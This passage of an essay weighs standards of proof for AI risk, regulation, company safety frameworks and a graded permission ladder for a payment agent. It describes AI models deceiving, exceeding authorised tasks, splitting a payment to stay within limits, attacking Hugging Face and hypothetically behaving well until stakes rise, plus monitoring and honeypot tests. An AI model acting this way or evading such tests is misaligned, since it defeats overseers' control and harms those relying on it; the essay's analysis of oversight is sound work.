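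Häggström (2026) argues by analogy instead of asking for proof. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* describes a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first compared the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive wants from AI developers to braking to 50 km/h. He now compares it to braking to 85 and writes, "You need to stop the car!"

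A driver in fog can go on without proof that the road is safe if they can stop within the distance they can see. On a dry road, with one second to react, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 28 metres from 50 km/h. In Häggström's fog, where drivers can hardly see their own hands, both speeds are far too fast, but walking pace might be safe with somebody on foot in front. The case for a complete stop therefore depends on whether AI developers would get any warning before a disaster, and on how much harm stopping would do. Parking a car harms nobody, but Bostrom counts the deaths that occur during any delay in AI as a harm of delaying.

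### The charge of demanding perfection

In The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli professor and retired general, complains that people "demand proof of absolute safety" before permitting an AI system. He thinks this amounts to demanding that the technology stop advancing. Society accepted cars without making them perfectly safe, and kept reducing the danger with seat belts, airbags and better roads. The human workers whom AI would replace aren't perfectly safe either, because they get tired and angry, make bad decisions and hide their mistakes.

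The insecticide study found that people do like removing a risk completely, so Ben-Israel's complaint has some basis. But of the demands in the table, only Bengio's comes close to absolute safety. Ben-Israel himself wants limits on what AI agents can access, monitoring of their behaviour, the ability to intervene, and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. Russell could call a strong version of that list "adequate safety measures". They may disagree about whether such measures would be enough for superintelligence. The comparison with cars doesn't help answer that question, because no car crash can kill everyone who might make cars safer afterwards.

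OpenAI has used the same complaint for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue for adopting imperfect regulation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, it promises to make sure "that perfect does not become the enemy of good". OpenAI wants governments to adopt "consensus safeguards" now and strengthen them as they learn, which is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend. The weakness of requiring consensus is that a developer can block a safeguard it dislikes by disagreeing.

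### How much weight the estimates can bear

The sceptics' best argument is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to base a policy on it. Governments have to choose which dangers to work on, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that they spend little time on alien invasions. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe the published probabilities as speculation made to look credible by being expressed as numbers.

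Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Nobody can check how accurate the same people's earlier judgements of this kind were. The estimates also vary widely. Papapetrou says zero, Alexander says 33%, and the typical AI researcher in a survey Alexander cites said 5–10%. A regulator with a threshold of 5% could therefore find an expert to support either decision.

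That is a strong objection to any law that depends on the risk being 8% rather than 3%, but a much weaker reason to do nothing. Letting development continue is a good policy only if the risk is low enough, so its supporters need an estimate too, even if they never write it down. Sceptics who think all the estimates are worthless also can't be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good. Some measures don't depend much on the estimate. For example, a rule that developers must report serious incidents would be worth the small burden whether the risk was 0.1% or 30%.

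The comparison with aliens is also unfair in one respect, because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, while nobody has seen an alien fleet on its way here.

### Whether alarm helps the companies

Kayser-Bril, of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, suspects that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy of casting doubt on the harms of its products. Their executives talk about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies seem like the only people able to control the technology. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training more powerful models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken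 the EU's AI Act.

This sequence also fits a simpler theory, that politicians and executives became worried after they saw what ChatGPT could do. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested a related claim, that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. They think ChatGPT's success better explains both the warnings and the growth. They also point out that many people who signed warnings about extinction have no AI company to protect. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this analysis also has an author with a stake in the debate.

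Companies can use doubt and alarm at the same time. Kayser-Bril notes that in a recent trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) sees executives' alarm as limiting the comparison with tobacco, but adds that executives who exaggerate the danger may persuade regulators to rely on them for guidance.

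None of this shows whether superintelligence is dangerous, since an executive can profit from a warning even if it is true. But it is relevant to who should be in charge. The possibility that a company's product might kill everyone is a very poor reason to let the company regulate itself.

### Different bars for different decisions

The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* after *Nature* told people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People who want others to take a catastrophe seriously therefore need only a credible argument, while people who want to dismiss it have to show that it is extremely unlikely.

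The B/(B + L) rule can show how far apart the bars should be. Suppose a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as an AI system's benefit is good. People should then refuse the system if the chance of disaster is above about one in 1,000. Now suppose an investigation would cost 1% of the benefit and have an even chance of revealing the danger, if there is one. It is worth doing whenever the chance of disaster is above:

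0.01/(0.5 × 1,000) = 1 in 50,000

If the risk is one in 10,000, people should pay for the investigation and use the system if nothing is found. A person can consistently call for an investigation on thin evidence and reject a ban because the evidence is thin. It is also consistent to take a danger seriously after one good argument but want many good arguments before declaring the system safe.

Price asks whether experts who dismiss the danger have allowed for being wrong. An expert might be 99% sure that the worry is baseless, and think that the chance of disaster is one in 100 if it isn't. The overall chance of disaster is then one in 10,000, which is high enough that even this expert should support investigating the danger.

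Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of managers demanding too much proof of danger. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. They had no proof, but they didn't need any to justify a short delay. NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether the company wanted to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of such a disaster at one in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put it at about one in 100.

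Price is less convincing on how safe AI should be. As a very crude upper limit, he suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million by his estimate. But he doesn't say what the AI equivalent of one flight is. If it is the release of a new frontier model, 50 releases a year would allow a yearly risk of one in 200,000. If the limit covers the whole future of AI, it is far stricter.

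The principle also doesn't justify a ban based on thin evidence, because a ban can have far greater downsides than an investigation. It applies to disasters that restrictions might cause as well, so anyone who takes a small chance of rogue AI seriously should also take seriously Bostrom's warning that a badly run pause could push AI work into military programmes.

### Telling a sincere demand from a stalling tactic

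When the consequences of error don't explain why someone sets two different bars, they may have chosen the bars to suit the answer they wanted. Bad faith is easiest to spot if the speaker states the bar in advance. Lofgren and Newsom asked for evidence in 2024, but in the phrases people quote, neither said how much would be enough. Supporters of SB 1047 can now point to the attack on Hugging Face, and opponents can reply that it caused no mass casualties. That argument would be much shorter if both sides had written down in 2024 what would count. The signatories of the superintelligence statement did name their conditions in advance, but they would need to define "broad scientific consensus" before anyone could tell whether developers had met that condition.

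A standard of proof is also suspect if no evidence could meet it in time. In a recent video, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that there is "no rational basis for concern" about AI becoming smarter than people, because nobody can say exactly what steps a machine would take to build such an AI. She reasoned that anyone who could would have built it already. Häggström (2026) answers in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that one could dismiss every technology that doesn't exist yet with the same argument. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. By Hattiangadi's standard, it would have been irrational to worry about atomic bombs until somebody knew how to make one. Bengio's condition, read literally, sets an impossible standard for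 trusting AI instead, because no test could show that an AI is incapable of harming anyone.

Most people find it hardest to apply the same standard to a conclusion they like. Sceptics who reject forecasts of catastrophe because there is no past data should judge forecasts that AI will cure most diseases just as strictly, since those forecasts have no past data either. People who distrust a model's good behaviour because it may have recognised the test should ask whether it also recognised the tests in which it behaved badly.

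Someone can fail all of these checks and still be right about AI, so the checks can't replace evidence about the technology. They are most useful to the people who would have to produce that evidence. Before researchers spend years trying to satisfy a critic, they should ask the critic to write down what result would be enough.

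## Rules for AI and trust by degrees

Lawmakers and AI companies have already written down some of what they would accept, though hardly any of it is a number.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs, education or public services. The provider of such a system must manage its risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The clause does not specify an acceptable probability of harm.

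The dispute over what "acceptable" means began with the drafts of the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) trace this phrase to EU rules on medical devices. Those rules define it so that a manufacturer can stop when reducing the risk further would worsen the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI draft left that definition out.

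The Commission had read the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let device manufacturers weigh costs, much as ALARP does. The standards body then told manufacturers selling in Europe to reduce every risk regardless of cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when a risk had been reduced enough. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

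Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which included reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. The final Act requires risks to be reduced "as far as technically feasible", which still leaves out cost. Read literally, that would be unworkable, because a prescription service can always add another physician's review, until a renewal costs more than an ordinary appointment. Companies will weigh costs whatever the wording, and a reasonableness test would at least make them show their calculations. It would also let them overstate their own costs, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and the people affected to have a say.

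For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that only selects models for closer scrutiny. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which requires a written framework for managing severe risks. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California makes large developers publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. This makes the companies' own promises legally enforceable.

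### Capability thresholds

Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which specify something a model can do and the safeguards the company must then have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice.

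In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Testers can check for an ability like this before release, which is the main advantage of capability thresholds. But "sufficiently minimized" doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI compared 12 companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept or set a measurable minimum for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for people trying to get around them.

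Several companies do define severe harm. xAI sets the line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the AI Act, sets the line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a company could accept a one-in-ten chance of such an incident, or only one in a million, without contradicting any of these definitions.

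SaferAI's overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. SaferAI had also helped write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42, but neither of these limitations explains the missing probabilities.

Some companies also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, as long as the overall risk doesn't rise. Withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale, but the condition on overall risk is important because, as Ziosi and colleagues warned, small increases can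 add up. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of its current value, it ends at 2.6%, although each release adds less than a quarter of a percentage point.

A safety standard can stop a release even if it has no published numerical threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's tests.

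The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standard can override its commercial plans. But the reports gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or by how much its successor passed.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for companies to avoid stating a probability. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. The same model can also do good and harm, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how much danger the benefits justify.

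They still recommend setting a risk limit before testing a model, so that the company can't adjust the limit to fit the result. Koessler and colleagues propose using the limit to set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to determine which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than one in 10,000. Suppose also that 20 would-be attackers a year ask the model for help, and its safeguards stop all but 5% of them. One person a year then gets help, on average, so the model may raise that person's chance of success by at most one in 10,000. If tests suggest that it would raise the chance by one in 1,000, the company needs safeguards that fail only 0.5% of the time:

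20 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000

The number of attackers is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But critics can challenge it, and the calculation produces a measurable target for the safeguards. SaferAI found no such target in any of the 12 frameworks. Koessler and colleagues want these numbers to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates improve. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit.

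Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a much harsher version of that last point in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Chauncey Starr, who also worked on nuclear safety, thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life.

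Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" from engineering while dropping the rigour behind them. In their view, developers use fear of China and of speculative catastrophes to justify putting AI into military systems that wouldn't meet established standards. They also reject average human performance as the standard for such systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

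They are right about systems that already have a safety threshold. A language model in a weapon or a reactor's controls should meet the limit for that function, even if the technology is new. But we can't infer from the nuclear limit what standard a general-purpose chatbot should meet. The charge about speculative catastrophes also doesn't fit many of the people who worry about them most, who want to prohibit superintelligence rather than speed up the use of AI.

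### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for stricter rules for their industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a zero-risk standard. The essay acknowledges that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but holds that the right choices can make them very small. It proposes legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

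1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors.
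5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a model is the largest change. Under a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised in June, a federal testing centre would evaluate models before release but couldn't stop them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. Amodei's version would let the government block a model based on the tests, but only against "an unacceptable risk to the public", and officials would still have to decide what that means.

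Anthropic has begun to apply the speed limit to itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that the proposed law would require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

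Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. If it took six more generations of models to reach the level of capability that worries him, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. A wait is also worthwhile only if it brings new evidence. Two weeks is long enough to repeat many alignment tests, but too short to find a fault that appears after months of use.

Two weeks before the essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. The waiting period is a partial answer. The fifth element is harder to implement because regulators would first have to agree on how to measure the rate of progress.

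OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

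OpenAI would track progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Developers can measure perplexity cheaply and compare it across models if they all use the same text. But it measures capability rather than danger, and further training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

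Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair until somebody names a limit, but it is less fair to the demand for safeguards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer at every threshold.

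### Staged release, autonomy and access

OpenAI's proposal is a form of graded trust, in which how much is permitted depends on the stakes and the evidence. Drug trials and legal standards of proof work similarly. Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question* reports that Altman endorsed the principle in April, writing that the company should relax constraints only when more evidence supports doing so.

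One way to apply trust by degrees is to release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, models train without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research system to stop, and it must then cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. Safeguards rarely include a number like this that an inspector could check, but the limit helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

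Another way is to limit what a system may do on its own. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a five-level scale of autonomy in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The examples below, from an office that pays suppliers, are added for illustration.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respond to direct prompts | Explain an invoice |
| 1 | Use tools within one turn, if a person confirms | Look up a supplier's record |
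| 2 | Carry out a plan with human checkpoints | Prepare a week's payments for approval |
| 3 | Work for long periods with authority over outside actions | Pay invoices for a month |
| 4 | Acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment | Rent more computing power and add agents |

Toh and Jain also want to limit who can use each system. Anyone could use less capable systems for learning, researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful. A system's capability, autonomy, area of use and purpose are each matched to one of these tiers, and the highest tier applies. A fairly weak model would therefore need strict controls if it ran part of a power grid.

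They don't want developers to publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, of the most powerful models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw it, so nobody can later narrow the access that publication gave. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model, for less than $200. Restricting access has drawbacks too, because outside researchers can't examine the model freely, and small organisations may struggle to pass the vetting.

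### When people stop checking

Users can also give a system more freedom without meaning to, by checking its work less carefully. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, and the person approving them catches 90% of the mistakes. One action in 1,000 then goes wrong. After months of good results, the person starts approving most actions without reading them and catches only 20% of the mistakes. One action in 125 now goes wrong, eight times as many, although the agent hasn't changed.

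A short run of success is no reason to stop checking an AI system. After 50 actions without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

People can also trust AI too little. In the diagnosis trial that Sánchez described, doctors with access to GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone, so they must often have missed or rejected good answers. The colonoscopy study suggested that people lose skill as they get used to AI help, which may make them less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

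An organisation can measure how well its staff check an agent's actions by planting a few harmless mistakes among them. If staff catch only half of the planted mistakes, the organisation shouldn't assume they catch 90% of the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

### A permission ladder for one agent

The office that pays suppliers could widen an agent's permissions in three steps. In the first step, the agent only drafts payments, and a clerk approves each one. A correct draft saves $2 of the clerk's time, and a wrong one costs $20 to sort out. The B/(B + L) rule therefore sets the acceptance threshold at an error rate of 2/22, or about 9%.

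At the second step, the agent schedules payments itself, and the clerk has a day to cancel them. This saves $4 per payment, but the clerk will miss some mistakes, so a wrong payment costs $400 on average. The threshold is about 1%. At the third step, the agent sends payments of up to $10,000 immediately, and the clerk can't cancel them. Each correct payment saves $5 and each wrong one costs $5,000 on average, so the threshold is about 0.1%.

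All these costs are invented. The rule of three gives the length of the clean record needed for 95% confidence.

| Step | Highest failure rate | Record needed, with no errors | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft payments | 9% | 33 old invoices with known answers | 15 wrong drafts in a batch of 100 |
| Schedule payments that the clerk can cancel | 1% | 300 drafts | 4 wrong payments in a batch of 100 |
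| Send up to $10,000 at once | 0.1% | 3,000 scheduled payments | 4 wrong payments in a batch of 1,000 |

Each step produces the evidence for the next, provided somebody later checks the results against the suppliers' records. An office with 100 invoices a day could reach the second step after three days of drafts without a mistake, and the third after another 30 working days without one. If the agent made one mistake during a step, it would need about 470 drafts instead of 300 to reach the second step, or 4,700 scheduled payments instead of 3,000 to reach the third.

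After too many errors, the agent goes back one step. An agent failing at exactly the highest acceptable rate would trigger this alarm by chance in about 2% of batches at each of the last two steps. If its true failure rate at the third step rose to 0.4%, the alarm would have a 57% chance of sounding within one batch of 1,000, after at least $20,000 of losses on average. The office should therefore start with a wider margin if it can. At a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the agent's mistakes cost as much as it saves.

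If the agent hides a mistake or goes beyond its permission even once, it should lose all its permissions until somebody finds the cause, because hidden errors make the whole record unreliable.

The office also needs limits that don't depend on the failure rate. If a fraudster emails new bank details in a supplier's name, the agent might send every payment for that supplier to the wrong account. The errors would share one cause, so the rule of three wouldn't apply. A daily spending limit would cap the loss, and a person could confirm every change of bank details.

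Somebody also has to look at the agent's actions together. An agent with a $10,000 limit could pay a $30,000 invoice in three parts, each within its permission. OpenAI had similar incidents with a new model designed to work for long periods. Steps that looked acceptable separately could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions.

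### From low stakes to high stakes

The main objection to a permission ladder is that good conduct at low stakes may not predict good conduct at high stakes. Large payments may involve kinds of contracts that the agent has never seen. A misaligned agent might also behave well until it could gain something important by misbehaving, so its record up to that point would look exactly like an aligned agent's.

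In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage, and that a swarm of them might take over the internet in six to 12 months. If that is right, we can infer very little about the next incident from the mild consequences of the first.

Suppose the office wants its agent to make payments of up to $1 million. A correct payment still saves $5, but a wrong one now costs $500,000 on average, so the threshold is about one in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the agent would steal a payment of this size, the risk is 1,000 times too high. Correct small payments would not reduce that risk, however many there were, because an agent waiting to steal a large payment would make the small ones correctly too.

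Better evidence would require situations where the stakes at least appear high. The office could mix fake million-dollar invoices into the agent's ordinary work, using a bank connection that secretly sends no money. It could also vary the amounts to see whether misconduct becomes more common as they rise. These tests work only if the agent can't tell the fake invoices from real ones.

Researchers could test whether the tests catch patient thieves by training some. Suppose they train 30 agents to steal only large payments, and the tests catch all 30. By the rule of three, the tests miss at most 10% of such agents, at 95% confidence. If the office's own agent then passes, the chance that it is a thief falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This assumes that an agent that became a thief by accident would be as easy to catch as one trained to steal.

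Even then, the risk is 100 times the threshold. To reach one in 100,000 this way, researchers would have to train about 3,000 thieves and catch every one. It would be much cheaper for the office to have a person check and sign every million-dollar payment.
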